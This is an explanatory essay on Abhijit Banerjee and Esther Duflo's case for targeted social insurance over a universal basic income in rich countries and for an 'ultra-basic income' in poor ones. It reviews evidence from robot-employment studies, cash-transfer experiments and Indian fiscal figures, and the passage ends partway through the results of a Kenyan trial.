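# Abhijit Banerjee on universal basic income and social insurance as responses to automation

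## The book and its argument about workers displaced by machines

Abhijit Banerjee is a development economist who studies which anti-poverty policies work. Born in Mumbai in 1961, he studied in Calcutta and Delhi, took a doctorate at Harvard in 1988 and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1993. He is best known for field experiments modelled on medical trials, in which researchers offer a programme to randomly chosen people or villages and compare their results with those of others who were not offered it. In Rajasthan, for instance, he and the economist Esther Duflo gave a bag of lentils to mothers who had their children vaccinated, and the vaccination rate rose. In 2019 the two shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with Michael Kremer of Harvard. Banerjee and Duflo, who are married, moved to the University of Zurich in July 2026 and keep part-time posts at MIT.

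Since 2019 Banerjee has also written and spoken about how to help people who lose their jobs to machines or imports. His answer relies on social insurance, a public system in which everyone shares the cost of protecting people against losses such as unemployment. He told MIT News in *Economics for hard times* that a person who loses a job is in a transition, and that the transition is "society's problem rather than only yours."

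The fullest statement of the argument is in Banerjee and Duflo (2019), *Good Economics for Hard Times*, which covers public disputes of the time, including immigration, trade, growth, climate change and automation. The book has nine chapters and a conclusion. Chapter 7, "Player Piano", discusses machines and then, at greater length, inequality and the taxation of top incomes. Chapter 9, "Cash and Care", discusses social policy. Much of the evidence for both is in the earlier chapters on migration and trade.

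In the preface, the authors admit that they have spent their lives studying poor people in poor countries and had to immerse themselves in many new literatures to write about rich countries. So they can often draw on their own experiments when discussing cash transfers in India or Indonesia, but they mostly report other economists' findings on laid-off American factory workers. They are open about the gaps in their knowledge, and Patel (2020), in *Book Review*, an assessment for the London School of Economics, describes their readiness to stress how little economists know as rare in the profession.

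### The proposal they were answering

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, including people with good jobs, that is large enough to live on. Nobody has to look for work or prove a need to receive it. Takami (2024), in *AI 'work-free society' may not be happier, says Banerjee of MIT*, an interview for Nikkei Asia, defines it more loosely, as a minimum income that the government guarantees to all citizens. A government could meet that guarantee by topping up only the incomes that fall below the minimum. Much of the dispute about UBI is over whether to do that or pay everyone.

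Universal basic income is an older idea than modern computing, but automation brought it new supporters. Andrew Yang, a former technology entrepreneur, campaigned on it in the 2020 US presidential race. Banerjee told Takami that it comes up constantly among "exactly the same people who know a lot about AI", whether they support the technology or criticise it. As he reconstructed their reasoning, machines will take many people's jobs, but society could still give those people money, perhaps enough that they need not work at all, and they could do some kind of creative work instead.

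Banerjee and Duflo dispute the view that losing a job hurts people mostly because they lose the wage, so a cheque can repair the harm.

### Robots, taxes and the limits of forecasting

"Player Piano" takes its title from Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel about an America in which machines do nearly all the work and most people are fed and housed but have nothing useful to do. The chapter does not estimate how many jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy. Banerjee and Duflo distrust economic prediction in general. They cite The Economist's check of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) growth forecasts between 2000 and 2014. Forecasts made two years ahead missed by 2.8 percentage points on average, about as badly as if the forecasters had predicted 4 percent every year. A forecast of employment under a technology that engineers are still inventing deserves even less trust, since growth is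 well measured and the IMF has a large team with good data.

In the autumn of 2018, Banerjee and Duflo asked ten thousand Americans questions that the University of Chicago's Booth School had already put to a panel of about forty leading academic economists. The public was more likely than the panel to expect robots and AI to cause widespread unemployment, and much less likely to expect the machines to create enough extra wealth to compensate the losers. Banerjee and Duflo did not assume that the economists were right, because they thought economists get wrapped up in their models and forget where the science stops.

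The book's main evidence on robots is the work of Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University, who studied what industrial robots had already done to American jobs. As PBS described the method, they measured how fast each of 19 industries adopted robots outside the United States between 1990 and 2007, then looked at where in America those industries had their workers. They used foreign data because an American factory town might buy robots when it was already in trouble or when it was booming, and either would distort a simple comparison of places with many robots and places with few. By their measure, a town full of car plants is heavily exposed if carmakers abroad were buying robots, whatever the local managers did. They compared commuting zones, which are clusters of counties within which people live and work.

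In the working paper that Banerjee and Duflo used, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated that each additional robot eliminated between 3 and 6.2 jobs. They found that the losses fell mainly on people without a college education who did routine manual work, with no offsetting gains in other sectors. They also reported that the effect of robots was distinct from that of imports from China and Mexico, and that the zones most exposed to robots had not followed a different trend before 1990.

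The estimate has since settled near the bottom of that range. In the published version, *Robots and Jobs*, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If about 60 percent of adults work, a thousand workers correspond to some 1,670 adults, and 0.2 percent of those is a little over three people. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports the published national result as 3.3 jobs lost per robot from 1993 to 2007, which is a better national figure to use today than 6.2.

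The finding about robots is solid but narrow. The data count only autonomous, reprogrammable machines with several uses as robots, which excludes single-purpose machinery and AI. The finding therefore can't be used to predict how a language model will affect an accounts department. It does establish that a wave of automation can leave a region with fewer jobs and lower pay for years, which is all Banerjee and Duflo need for the rest of their argument.

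They also argue that American firms automate too much because the tax system makes machines artificially cheap relative to people. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker but not on a robot, and can write off the robot's cost. The figures that best illustrate this are again Acemoglu's, published a year after the book. Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* reported his estimate that the US tax on capital had fallen to around 5 percent while the tax on labour stayed around 25 percent. In an interview with MIT News, Acemoglu imagined a task for which staff would cost a firm $950,000 a year and software $1 million. Before tax, the firm should keep the staff. After a 25 percent tax on labour and a 5 percent tax on software, the staff cost nearly $1.19 million and the software $1.05 million, so the firm replaces them with software that is no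 better at the job. MIT Sloan gives self-checkout kiosks as an example of what Acemoglu and his co-authors call "so-so technology", which replaces workers but hardly raises productivity.

Firms also have reasons besides taxes to automate. Banerjee and Duflo told Andy Fitch, who interviewed them for the Los Angeles Review of Books, that a dominant firm without close competitors has little reason to innovate, and that when it does, it typically looks for ways to cut labour costs. They added that employers who cannot find migrants to hire often buy machines instead of hiring local workers. In their account, firms decide whether to automate in response to prices and rules, so a government can influence that decision.

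The effect of tax reform depends on how good the machines are. A tax gap of twenty percentage points changes an employer's choice only where worker and machine cost about the same. If software can do a task for a hundredth of the wage, even a perfectly neutral tax code will not save the job. Tax reform might reduce pointless automation, but a great many people would still need help.

### The sticky economy

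Banerjee and Duflo argue that when jobs vanish in one place and appear in another, workers mostly don't follow them. They call the economy sticky because people and capital move slowly from declining places and industries to growing ones. They disagree with old-school economists, who could stay calm about job losses because they expected workers to move to the new jobs.

They told Fitch that 7 percent of Americans moved to another county each year in the 1950s, and that fewer than 4 percent did by the late 2010s. Greece is a starker case of people staying put. Unemployment there reached 27 percent in 2013 and 2014, and Greeks had the right to work anywhere in the European Union, yet at most 3 percent of the population seems to have left between 2010 and 2015.

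The most telling evidence comes from an experiment in Rangpur, a district of Bangladesh where people go hungry every year before the harvest. A charity told some villagers, chosen at random, what they could earn in the cities, but this had no effect on migration. It then offered others $11.50, roughly the fare, and a few days' food on condition that they went, and migration rose by 22 percent. Almost all the extra migrants found work, and their families ate about 50 percent more calories. Yet only about half of them went back to the city the next year, though they knew from experience that the jobs were there. If hunger and a proven job are not enough to make people move, displaced workers are unlikely to move for a job advertised two states away.

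People who stay have sensible reasons. If they moved, they would leave behind friends and relatives who help in an emergency, and they would have to find housing and childcare among strangers. Banerjee and Duflo also emphasize a less obvious loss. Employers give responsible jobs to people they know and trust, so a worker of 40 who has risen to such a job at home would have to start again at the bottom elsewhere, losing standing even if the move raised their pay.

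Capital is also slow to move. A small American business may have to borrow from a loan shark at 3 percent a week, while a large, established one pays its bank about 3 percent a year, so new firms do not always open where workers are idle. When a town's main industry fails, its workers stop spending, and restaurants and shops then close. Many of the laid-off workers stay in the town and eventually leave the labour force. MIT News reports this pattern in countries that opened up to Chinese goods, where the working-age population did not fall in the areas that the imports hit hardest. It also notes that people who lose a job after the age of 50 die earlier than those who keep working.

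The county figures on their own prove less than they seem to, because they cover everyone who moves, for any reason, and the fall over sixty years could have causes unrelated to lost jobs. The evidence on trade is firmer, but it concerns imports rather than machines. The robot study supports applying it to machines. The share of people with a job in the exposed zones fell and did not recover, as it would have if displaced workers had quickly found other work, nearby or far away.

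### The argument of "Cash and Care"

With job loss a lasting condition for many people, the form of the help matters a good deal. The reasoning of the ninth chapter comes to four steps:

1. Losing a job takes away income, and it also takes away standing, meaning the respect of other people and the sense of being useful to them.
2. Help must restore both.
3. Rich and poor countries differ in what their governments can observe and in what work means. A rich state has payroll and tax records that show who lost a job and what it paid. A poor state mostly lacks them, because so many of its citizens work for themselves or without a contract. And in rich countries a career is a large part of who people take themselves to be, while most people in poor countries never had a career of that kind to lose.
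4. So the remedies differ. Rich countries should give displaced workers generous, targeted help, including help to work again. Poor countries should consider a very small universal payment, which the authors call an ultra-basic income.

Banerjee summed up the second step in the UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Esther Duflo & Abhijit Banerjee*: "We should restore not just people's earnings but way of living." The idea draws on a small firm that he and Duflo saw near Paris and described in TIME's *We Can Help Poor People by Treating Them With Respect* (2019), an essay adapted from the book. The firm, set up by the anti-poverty organisation ATD Fourth World, gives permanent jobs to people in extreme poverty. One of them, Chantal, was a nurse until an accident disabled her. She lost custody of her four children and then her home. At the firm she started with cleaning, moved on to software and became one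 of its leaders. Banerjee and Duflo concluded that people need not solve their other problems before they start work, since work can be part of how they recover. The firm has fewer than a dozen such workers and struggles to get by, so it illustrates their idea but cannot show how often work helps people in this way.

The second step is also the one a supporter of UBI should challenge. "Respect" has two meanings in this argument. One is how officials treat a person who asks for help, and Banerjee and Duflo harshly criticize the suspicion and paperwork that claimants meet. A UBI does rather well in this sense, since nobody has to plead for it. The other is having a role that other people value, which a payment cannot supply. Their case against UBI depends on the second meaning, and requires evidence that most people get that role from a job and would not find it elsewhere.

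The third step is a different sort of claim because half of it describes the state of government records around 2019, which can improve. If a poor country became able to identify who has lost what, it could move toward the rich-country remedy without anyone's values changing.

### Banerjee on AI and jobs in 2024

Four years after the book, Banerjee was more willing to say which jobs would disappear. When Takami asked him how serious a threat AI was to employment, he pointed to India's large business process outsourcing industry, which does office work for companies abroad. He said AI should be able to do more and more of that work, such as medical transcription, the typing up of doctors' dictated notes. Some of the damage would be lower pay, depending on how flexible wages are, but he thought that in the end "a lot of those jobs will be lost."

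Banerjee would not guess how many of these workers could "upskill" and become "a different kind of user of AI", which he called the much harder question in the short term. This differs a little from the retraining that governments usually offer, which prepares people for another trade. He was picturing people who stay near their old work and direct the machine that now does it. He wanted public money for AI in education partly because better-taught people might end up in very different kinds of jobs.

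The example does not fit neatly into the book's division between rich and poor countries. An Indian transcriptionist lives in a poor country but resembles a displaced worker in a rich one, because she draws a salary from a firm that keeps records and has a skilled occupation to lose. An ultra-basic income would keep her from starving but would not address the rest of her loss. By the logic of the third step, she should get the rich-country remedy, but her government has far less money to pay for it.

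## Why they doubt a universal basic income in rich countries

The usual proposal for the United States is the one Andrew Yang campaigned on, $1,000 a month for every adult. The Economic Strategy Group's *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) puts the cost of a slightly smaller payment, $10,000 a year, at about $2.5 trillion. That implies 250 million adults. At $12,000 each, Yang's payment would cost $3 trillion a year. The federal government collected about $3.3 trillion in 2018, so the payment would have taken nine-tenths of its revenue before it spent anything on pensions, health care or defence. Revenue has grown since then, so $1,000 a month would take a smaller share today, but it would also buy less.

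Estimates nearer $4 trillion, such as the one in the World Economic Forum's *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer* (2019), include children. To pay them too, the government would have to double its tax revenue unless it made large savings elsewhere, and savings alone would not be enough. A reviewer in Business Standard put the cost of paying every American at $3.9 trillion, about $1.3 trillion more than existing welfare programmes, which implies that those programmes cost some $2.6 trillion. A total that large must include public pensions and health care for the elderly. If Congress abolished all those programmes, it would still be $400 billion short of paying adults alone, and a disabled person whose benefits and medical care had been worth more than $12,000 would be worse off.

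These totals overstate the burden in one respect, because many people would hand the money back in tax. Suppose the average adult has an income of $60,000 and Congress pays for the UBI with an extra 20 percent tax on all income. Someone on $60,000 pays $12,000 more in tax and gets $12,000 back. Someone on $30,000 comes out $6,000 ahead, and someone on $120,000 ends up $12,000 behind. Much of the $3 trillion therefore returns to the people who paid it. But everyone, including the person who breaks even, keeps 20 cents less of each additional dollar, and Congress can no longer use that very large tax increase to pay for something else.

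An income of $1,000 a month is barely enough to live on, which is part of the definition of a UBI. The Business Standard reviewer doubted that it would pay for a comfortable life even in the cheapest parts of the country.

### Equal payments for unequal losses

In their interview with Fitch, Banerjee and Duflo objected less to the total spending on a UBI than to who would get the money. They contrasted a 50-year-old who has lost a furniture-making job in South Carolina with a 25-year-old who has just moved to New York. The furniture worker needs more help, but a UBI pays them both the same. They argued that if the government concentrates its money on the people who need it most, it can be much more generous to each of them.

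One percent of the $3 trillion is $30 billion, enough to give a million displaced workers $30,000 a year each, two and a half times the UBI.

But the government has to know who the displaced workers are. In Banerjee and Duflo's 2020 conversation at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), Banerjee said that a UBI would probably suit a country where targeting is hard, but that America can often predict who will be hurt. When America opened to trade with China, economists could have named the places that would suffer, and the government could have helped people there in advance. It is less certain that anyone could predict whom AI will hurt.

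This is their best argument against a UBI, but it applies only to people who have lost something an official can identify. A school-leaver who never gets a first job, because software now does the work beginners used to do, has no lost wage to replace and no redundancy notice to show. The same is true of someone who has spent ten years looking after a parent. Unlike a programme for displaced workers, a UBI would reach both of them. The case for targeting is therefore much stronger if the rest of the welfare system already looks after such people, which it does better in Denmark than in Texas.

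### Money and meaning

According to the book, a cheque replaces lost income but does not restore social standing, however well the government targets it. As summarised in The Record's *Economics, Reimagined* (2020), the argument is that a UBI in a rich country would be only a band-aid for the isolation that follows job losses.

Banerjee said at UNSW that a UBI does not even try to provide "anything close to meaning", and that the loss of meaning had done critical harm. He expected AI to make the problem much worse and wanted governments to start preparing. He thought the state could hire everyone, but he also wanted to see forms of self-employment that people would find more fulfilling. The first step, he thought, was to change how people talk about the unemployed and stop blaming them for being out of work.

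Four years later he told Takami something slightly different, that "people actually find it very difficult to occupy themselves by themselves." He said that people are used to structured lives and that many are afraid of not knowing what to do with their time. He pointed to the rise in opioid deaths in parts of America where jobs had disappeared. At UNSW he had talked about meaning rather than filling the day. A busy person can still feel useless, so evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other.

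In *A guaranteed income won't stop people from wanting to work*, an essay for the Wall Street Journal, Banerjee and Duflo (2025) dispute the fear that free money makes people lazy. Standard economic theory gives some grounds for the fear, since people with more unearned income can afford more free time and so should work less, which economists call an income effect. Behavioural economists add that people may take time off now even when working would give them experience that leads to a better job later. Banerjee and Duflo reply with evidence from around the world, including the "graduation" programmes pioneered by the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC. These programmes give very poor families some support and an asset such as a cow or a sewing machine, and the families generally work as much as others or more.

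The 2025 essay repeats their view that support does not make people lazy. This shifts their emphasis but does not amount to a conversion to UBI, because laziness was never among their reasons for doubting it, and the point leaves their own objections unanswered. At UNSW, Banerjee had already called the idea that support makes people lazy a relic of the English poor-law debates and said that studies of cash transfers found no evidence for it. They told Fitch much the same.

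If people still want to work after the money arrives, a UBI does not take meaning away from them, but it doesn't give back what they lost with the job either. The argument about meaning is therefore a reason to offer displaced workers something besides cash. It becomes a reason to reject a UBI only when combined with the cost, because a government that has spent $3 trillion on equal payments will have little left for anything else.

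### The experiments behind the claim

Banerjee supported his view with two experiments when he spoke to Takami. He said that one of his former students had offered people in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh a choice between less money with work and more money without it, and that they preferred to work. The study is *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* by Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), but its main experiment did not give participants a choice.

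They recruited 745 refugees between the ages of 18 and 45, none of whom had worked in the previous two weeks, and randomly assigned the blocks of the camp in which they lived to three groups for eight weeks:

- A control group received 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a short weekly survey.
- A cash group received 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for answering the same survey.
- A work group received the same 450 taka, but as pay for about three days' work a week. Workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all.

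The cash group and the work group got the same money, so any difference between them came from the work. Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and people's sense of control over their lives into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group, while cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. The workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group and reported fewer days of illness. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are less affected by a wish to please the interviewer. Eight weeks of part-time work reduced depression more than a year of weekly counselling had for refugee mothers in the same camps.

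The choice that Banerjee described came afterwards, and only the work group faced it. Hussam and colleagues offered its members one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered those volunteers 200 taka, about $2.50, to answer a brief survey instead, and 78 percent of them still preferred to work unpaid, or about 55 percent of the whole work group. The paper's abstract and that of the published version both give 66 percent, but multiplying the detailed results gives the lower figure. Banerjee's summary is therefore fair, and even a little understated, since these people gave up money to work for no pay. But he left out that they had already done the job for two months and that the offer was for a single week.

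The study also supports the book's argument about respect more than his remark about filling time. If work had helped by relieving boredom, the people who had been most idle should have gained most, and they did not. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference either, although Hussam and colleagues caution that any regular job imposes some structure. They could best document a change in how people ranked their own value to their families. Among men, that ranking rose with work and fell with cash, while among women it rose with both. Men in the camps expect to be breadwinners, and a man who receives money without working for it may feel that he has failed in that role.

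Banerjee said even less about his other example, an experiment in Uganda in which people preferred being paid for work to being paid for not working. He named no authors, but he was very probably referring to *Work Over Just Cash* (2023), in which Macchi and Stalder thank him for discussing it with them. They studied 399 small grain-processing firms in Kampala and asked 449 workers whether they would rather receive money from an anonymous employer as a gift or as pay for a task at the firm. The workers chose the task 87.8 percent of the time. When the gift was 3,000 shillings, a little under a dollar, 57 percent still preferred to work for 500 shillings.

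Unlike the refugees, these people had full-time jobs, working more than ten hours a day, six days a week, so they are unlikely to have lacked things to do. Their choices stayed the same even when Macchi and Stalder made some of the work pure busywork. When asked for their reasons, the workers most often said that people should work for their money. Fewer spoke of dignity or mental health. In *Informal Redistribution Through Work*, a later version of the study, Macchi and Stalder accordingly describe the motives as normative. So the workers were following a rule about when it is fair to accept money from someone, which is different from finding meaning in sweeping a floor. The rule may not apply to a UBI, which every citizen would receive by right, but a voter who believes in the rule is unlikely to support a UBI.

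These findings may not fully carry over to a rich country. The law bars the refugees from formal employment, and only 11 percent of them had worked in the previous month. Nearly four in five met the criteria for depression. A few hours of undemanding work for a kindly employer may be worth a great deal to them, but it does not follow that the fortieth hour in an Ohio warehouse is worth anything beyond the wage. Hussam and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and warn against extending it to other settings. It fits best where life is most like the camp, such as in a town where the only large employer has closed and nobody is hiring, which is the case Banerjee and Duflo worry about most. But neither experiment tested a secure income, which $5 a week for two months does not provide.

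### Paying people in Texas, Illinois and Germany

A much closer test ran in the United States from November 2020 to October 2023. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or fairly low incomes in and around Dallas and Chicago. For three years, two non-profits paid a random 1,000 of them $1,000 a month, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 $50 a month. Household income had averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent. The researchers used surveys, state employment records and a phone app in which participants recorded how they spent whole days.

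The recipients worked less. In the revision of January 2026, their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower than the control group's, a slightly larger difference than the 3.9 points Vivalt and colleagues had estimated in September 2025. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week. Excluding the payments, each recipient's income was about $1,800 a year lower, and the gap widened as the study went on. For every dollar they received, their households earned about 28 cents less.

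The title of the Wall Street Journal essay is accurate, because nearly all the recipients who would have worked anyway went on working. But the essay needs correcting, because they worked less than before, and Banerjee and Duflo have sometimes claimed that people would work just as much. They told Fitch that no evidence showed a more generous system would make people work less, which is no longer true. Econlib's *Duflo and Banerjee's Deficient Thinking on Incentives, Part I* had already criticised their earlier writing for repeatedly proving that the poor don't stop working when welfare becomes more generous, when economists had claimed only that the poor would work less. BRAC's programmes do not settle the question either, because a family with a new cow has more work to do and more to gain from doing it, whereas a monthly payment creates no work.

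The German pilot, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, found no such fall. It paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and the researchers reported in April 2025 that recipients still worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and most already had steady work, whereas only 58 percent of the American participants had a job at the start. With so few recipients, the trial could also have missed a fall of an hour a week, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

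Neither trial can show what a permanent UBI would do. People are unlikely to give up a career for a payment that ends in three years, so a permanent one might reduce work more. Nobody in the trials paid the extra tax that a national scheme would need, which would reduce the reward for working while the UBI reduced the need to work. The age limit of 40 also excluded the furniture worker.

### A life outside the labour market

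Some defenders of UBI would not mind if people worked fewer hours. The MIT Press Reader's *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into* criticises other supporters for boasting that recipients of a guaranteed income in Stockton, California, found jobs, because this implies that turning down a job is a bad result.

Robert Skidelsky, the biographer of Keynes, argued for a UBI in Project Syndicate's *Playing by the Rules*. Keynes had foreseen in the 1930s that machines would put people out of work, and saw this as a chance to move from work towards leisure. Skidelsky argues that a UBI would let ordinary people live outside the labour market, as the rich always could. They could take a job they liked, refuse one they didn't, or spend their time on unpaid activities. He thinks it makes little sense to keep work at the centre of life once machines make it scarce.

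One direct objection to Banerjee and Duflo is that people do need meaning but don't need an employer to get it. Many people put up with dull or degrading jobs because they have rent to pay. An income that nobody could take away would let them leave. It could also support someone who cares for a relative or runs a youth club, unpaid work that other people value highly.

Banerjee told Takami that telling people to find their own amusement is "actually not so easy to implement." The American trial gives him some support. When recipients worked less, they spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients who were out of work stayed out about 0.8 months longer, on an average of 7.8 months, but did not find better jobs, although the researchers asked about working conditions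 in great detail. Recipients were happier than the control group in the first year, but not after that.

Skidelsky could fairly reply that he had promised people leisure, which they don't have to justify by taking a course. The finding on job quality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because employers in Dallas had no reason to improve their jobs when only a few hundred people in the region could afford to refuse them. If every worker could, employers might have to, and no trial of this size can test that. The opioid deaths are weaker evidence than Banerjee suggests too, since those communities lost their wages along with their work and received no basic income to replace them.

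His argument about social standing is stronger. The rich man who never had a job did not lose his neighbours' respect, because they did not expect him to have one. A laid-off machinist's neighbours do expect him to work, and the refugee men who thought less of themselves after receiving cash already knew what was expected of them. Such expectations can change. If machines did most of the work for a generation, people might well come to respect one another for other things, but a furniture worker who is 50 now would be past retirement age by then.

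## An ultra-basic income for poor countries

Banerjee and Duflo favour an ultra-basic income for poor countries, which would be small because their governments could not afford more. Like a UBI, it would be open to everyone, regardless of work or need. People would go to a cash machine once a week and identify themselves with a fingerprint or a similar check, whether or not they took any money out. Banerjee and Duflo expect the trip to be too much bother for the well-off, and the check to stop anyone from drawing money in the name of people who don't exist. Disabled people would have another way to collect, as would everyone else when the technology failed.

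On top of this payment, the very poor would get larger transfers linked to preventive health care and schooling. Banerjee and Duflo would not enforce these conditions strictly. In Morocco, a payment that the government merely described as help with education costs changed families' behaviour about as much as one with enforced conditions.

### The sums for India

The book's example comes from the Indian finance ministry's Economic Survey of 2017, which discussed paying 75 percent of the population 7,620 rupees a year, or 21 rupees a day. That was about $120 at the exchange rate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), and $430 at purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for India's lower prices. The ministry put the cost at 4.9 percent of GDP. A rough calculation gives the same result, since paying three-quarters of India's roughly 1.3 billion people would have cost 7.4 trillion rupees,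 out of a GDP of some 152 trillion. The Survey's chapter on the subject, the Government of India's *Universal Basic Income*, gives a range of 4 to 5 percent.

It is more doubtful whether anyone could live on the money. Governance Now's *Universal Basic Income* reprints the ministry's calculation, which starts from the 2011–12 poverty line of 893 rupees a month, or 10,716 a year. The ministry wanted to lift all but the poorest 0.45 percent of Indians above that line. The poorest person in the group it aimed to lift needed another 5,400 rupees a year, or 7,620 in 2016–17 after inflation. The payment therefore covers only about half of the poverty line. It ends poverty for people who already have the other half, but a labourer who had lost all other income would still be far below the line. Banerjee and Duflo say only that the sum is "perhaps enough to survive on."

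They would raise most of the money by closing other programmes. India's main fertiliser, petroleum and food subsidies cost 2.07 percent of GDP in 2014–15, and its ten largest central welfare schemes cost 1.38 percent. Abolishing them all would pay for 70 percent of the ultra-basic income, and the government would have to find nearly 1.5 percent of GDP elsewhere. A poor family that lost its cheap grain would also gain less than 7,620 rupees a head overall. Banerjee nevertheless thought the politics manageable. In *We make space for so many vanity projects*, a 2019 interview with The Caravan given while he was advising the opposition Congress party on a minimum-income guarantee, he said a UBI was not impossible to implement in India.

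Much poorer countries could not copy the scheme unless foreign donors paid most of the cost. Banerjee, Niehaus and Suri (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the Developing World*, calculated that the median low-income country collected $286 per person in tax in 2016, at PPP. India's payment, spread over the whole population, comes to about $320 per person. A typical low-income government could spend all its tax revenue on an ultra-basic income and still fall short. Foreign aid would add a median of $77 per person. The proposal suits a country like India, which is poor but not among the poorest.

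### Why the conclusion reverses

Targeted help depends on income records that poor states mostly lack. In *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, Hanna and Olken (2018) cite estimates that 87.5 percent of working Indonesians and 79 percent of working Peruvians earn too little to pay income tax, so the tax office has no information about them.

Governments that try to find the poor anyway make many mistakes. The Indian finance ministry found that the districts that together held 40 percent of the country's poor received less than 40 percent of the money from each of the big welfare schemes it examined, and less than 25 percent from the school-meals and sanitation schemes. Banerjee and colleagues report in the 2019 review that, in the state of Karnataka, the officials who decided which households counted as poor routinely broke the rules, and petty bribery was widespread. Officials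 have fewer opportunities to take bribes when they must enrol everyone.

Lists of the poor also go out of date. In the seven studies of household incomes or spending that the review cites, between 24 and 61 percent of households that started in the poorest fifth later reached the middle fifth or higher. Governments often leave years between surveys, so a list that was accurate at first would soon include many people who had escaped poverty and miss others who had fallen into it.

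India runs a large programme that doesn't need a list of who is poor. Its rural employment guarantee offers every rural family 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage, usually on building sites, and people with better options don't apply. Banerjee and Duflo credit it with raising private wages. But village governments have to create millions of jobs, and many don't. In Bihar, the poorest state, fewer than half of those who want the work get it, and those who do may wait months for their pay.

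Another argument for a universal payment is that people can take more risks when they know they will be able to eat next year. Rural Indian families often keep land that earns them little, because they could grow food on it if all else failed. When the government of West Bengal tried to buy farmland for industry, it met such furious resistance that it lost power. The farmers had wanted the promise of a job in exchange. Banerjee and Duflo suggest that with a guaranteed income they might have sold more readily, and some might have moved to places with better work.

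The evidence for this is indirect. In trials in India and China, farmers with subsidised crop insurance switched to riskier and more profitable crops. But insurance pays out when the harvest fails, whereas a basic income pays the same small sum every year, and the 2019 review says economists know very little about how income affects risky investment. The review makes a more modest case for a basic income. Some poor people can't borrow, others can't insure themselves, and others have lost hope, and a government can't tell who has which problem. Cash is seldom the best remedy for any one of these problems, but it usually helps a little with each.

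Banerjee and his co-authors also remark that developing countries already look like "one possible future" for rich ones. Few people there hold stable full-time jobs, many piece together part-time work, and governments never based their policies on everyone having a job. If automation makes work in rich countries equally irregular, both of the book's reasons for treating them differently from poor countries would weaken. Their governments would find it harder to tell who has lost a job, and fewer people would have had a career to lose.

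### Cash and work

The American recipients of $1,000 a month worked somewhat less than their control group, but most evidence from poor countries suggests that cash transfers do not reduce work. Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and the economist Gabriel Kreindler re-examined randomised trials of seven government cash programmes, which gave families transfers worth 4 to 20 percent of their consumption. According to Hanna and Olken's summary, the four found no systematic evidence that any of the programmes reduced work.

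A much larger synthesis, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) first issued in 2024, pooled 115 studies of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers found that, on average, the money raised both the amount people worked and their monthly income. Knight (2026) reproduces the summary in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*.

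That is the opposite of the income effect, which assumes that people could already work as much as they wanted at a steady wage. A woman who sews well but can't afford a sewing machine has little paid work to give up. If she buys one with a transfer, each hour of her time is worth more and she works longer. Sri Lankan business owners who received $200 grants earned an extra 5.85 percent a month on the money. But the women in that trial gained nothing, and similar grants to farmers and tailors in Ghana did not raise earnings.

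A lack of customers can limit a small business as much as a lack of capital. A village shopkeeper may sit idle for half the day because her neighbours have no money, and if they all receive a transfer, she has more to do. This effect occurs only when many people in one place get money, so trials that pay a few scattered households miss it.

Worry may also make people less productive. Supreet Kaur and colleagues tested this among low-paid Indian piece-rate workers by giving some of them part of their earned wages before the usual payday. The early payment did not make them richer, but their output rose by 7 percent. In *Does Poverty Change Labor Supply*, Banerjee and three co-authors offered paid work making bags to people from poor households in northern Ghana, some of whom had received grants through an aid programme. Those who had received the grants worked more, and the researchers thought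 that obstacles to borrowing or finding work could not fully explain this. They favoured a psychological explanation, in which a higher income makes people more productive. However, the programme included much more than cash. According to the 2019 review, a separate comparison in Ghana found that the full package, with training and regular visits, led to a lasting rise in earnings, but an asset alone did not.

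### The Kenya experiment

None of these programmes promised everyone in a community an income for many years. The first large trial to do so is in Bomet and Siaya, two poor rural counties of Kenya, where 85 percent of households had gone hungry at some point in the year before the trial began. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after about two years. Two of the researchers, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, the American charity that makes the payments by mobile phone.

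The researchers randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. Every adult in three of the groups received money, about 23,000 people in all. Each adult in the long-term group gets $0.75 a day ($1.88 at PPP), paid monthly for twelve years and meant to cover basic food and perhaps a little health care and schooling. Averaged over all villagers, including children, who receive nothing, this is about $325 per person a year at PPP, so the trial is closer to a test of India's ultra-basic income than of a UBI.

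| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult | Number of businesses | Businesses' net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years | +14% | +52% |
| Short-term | 80 | $0.75 a day for 2 years | +5% (not significant) | +27% |
| Lump sum | 71 | about $500, in two parts | +20% | +65% |
| Control | 100 | nothing | – | – |

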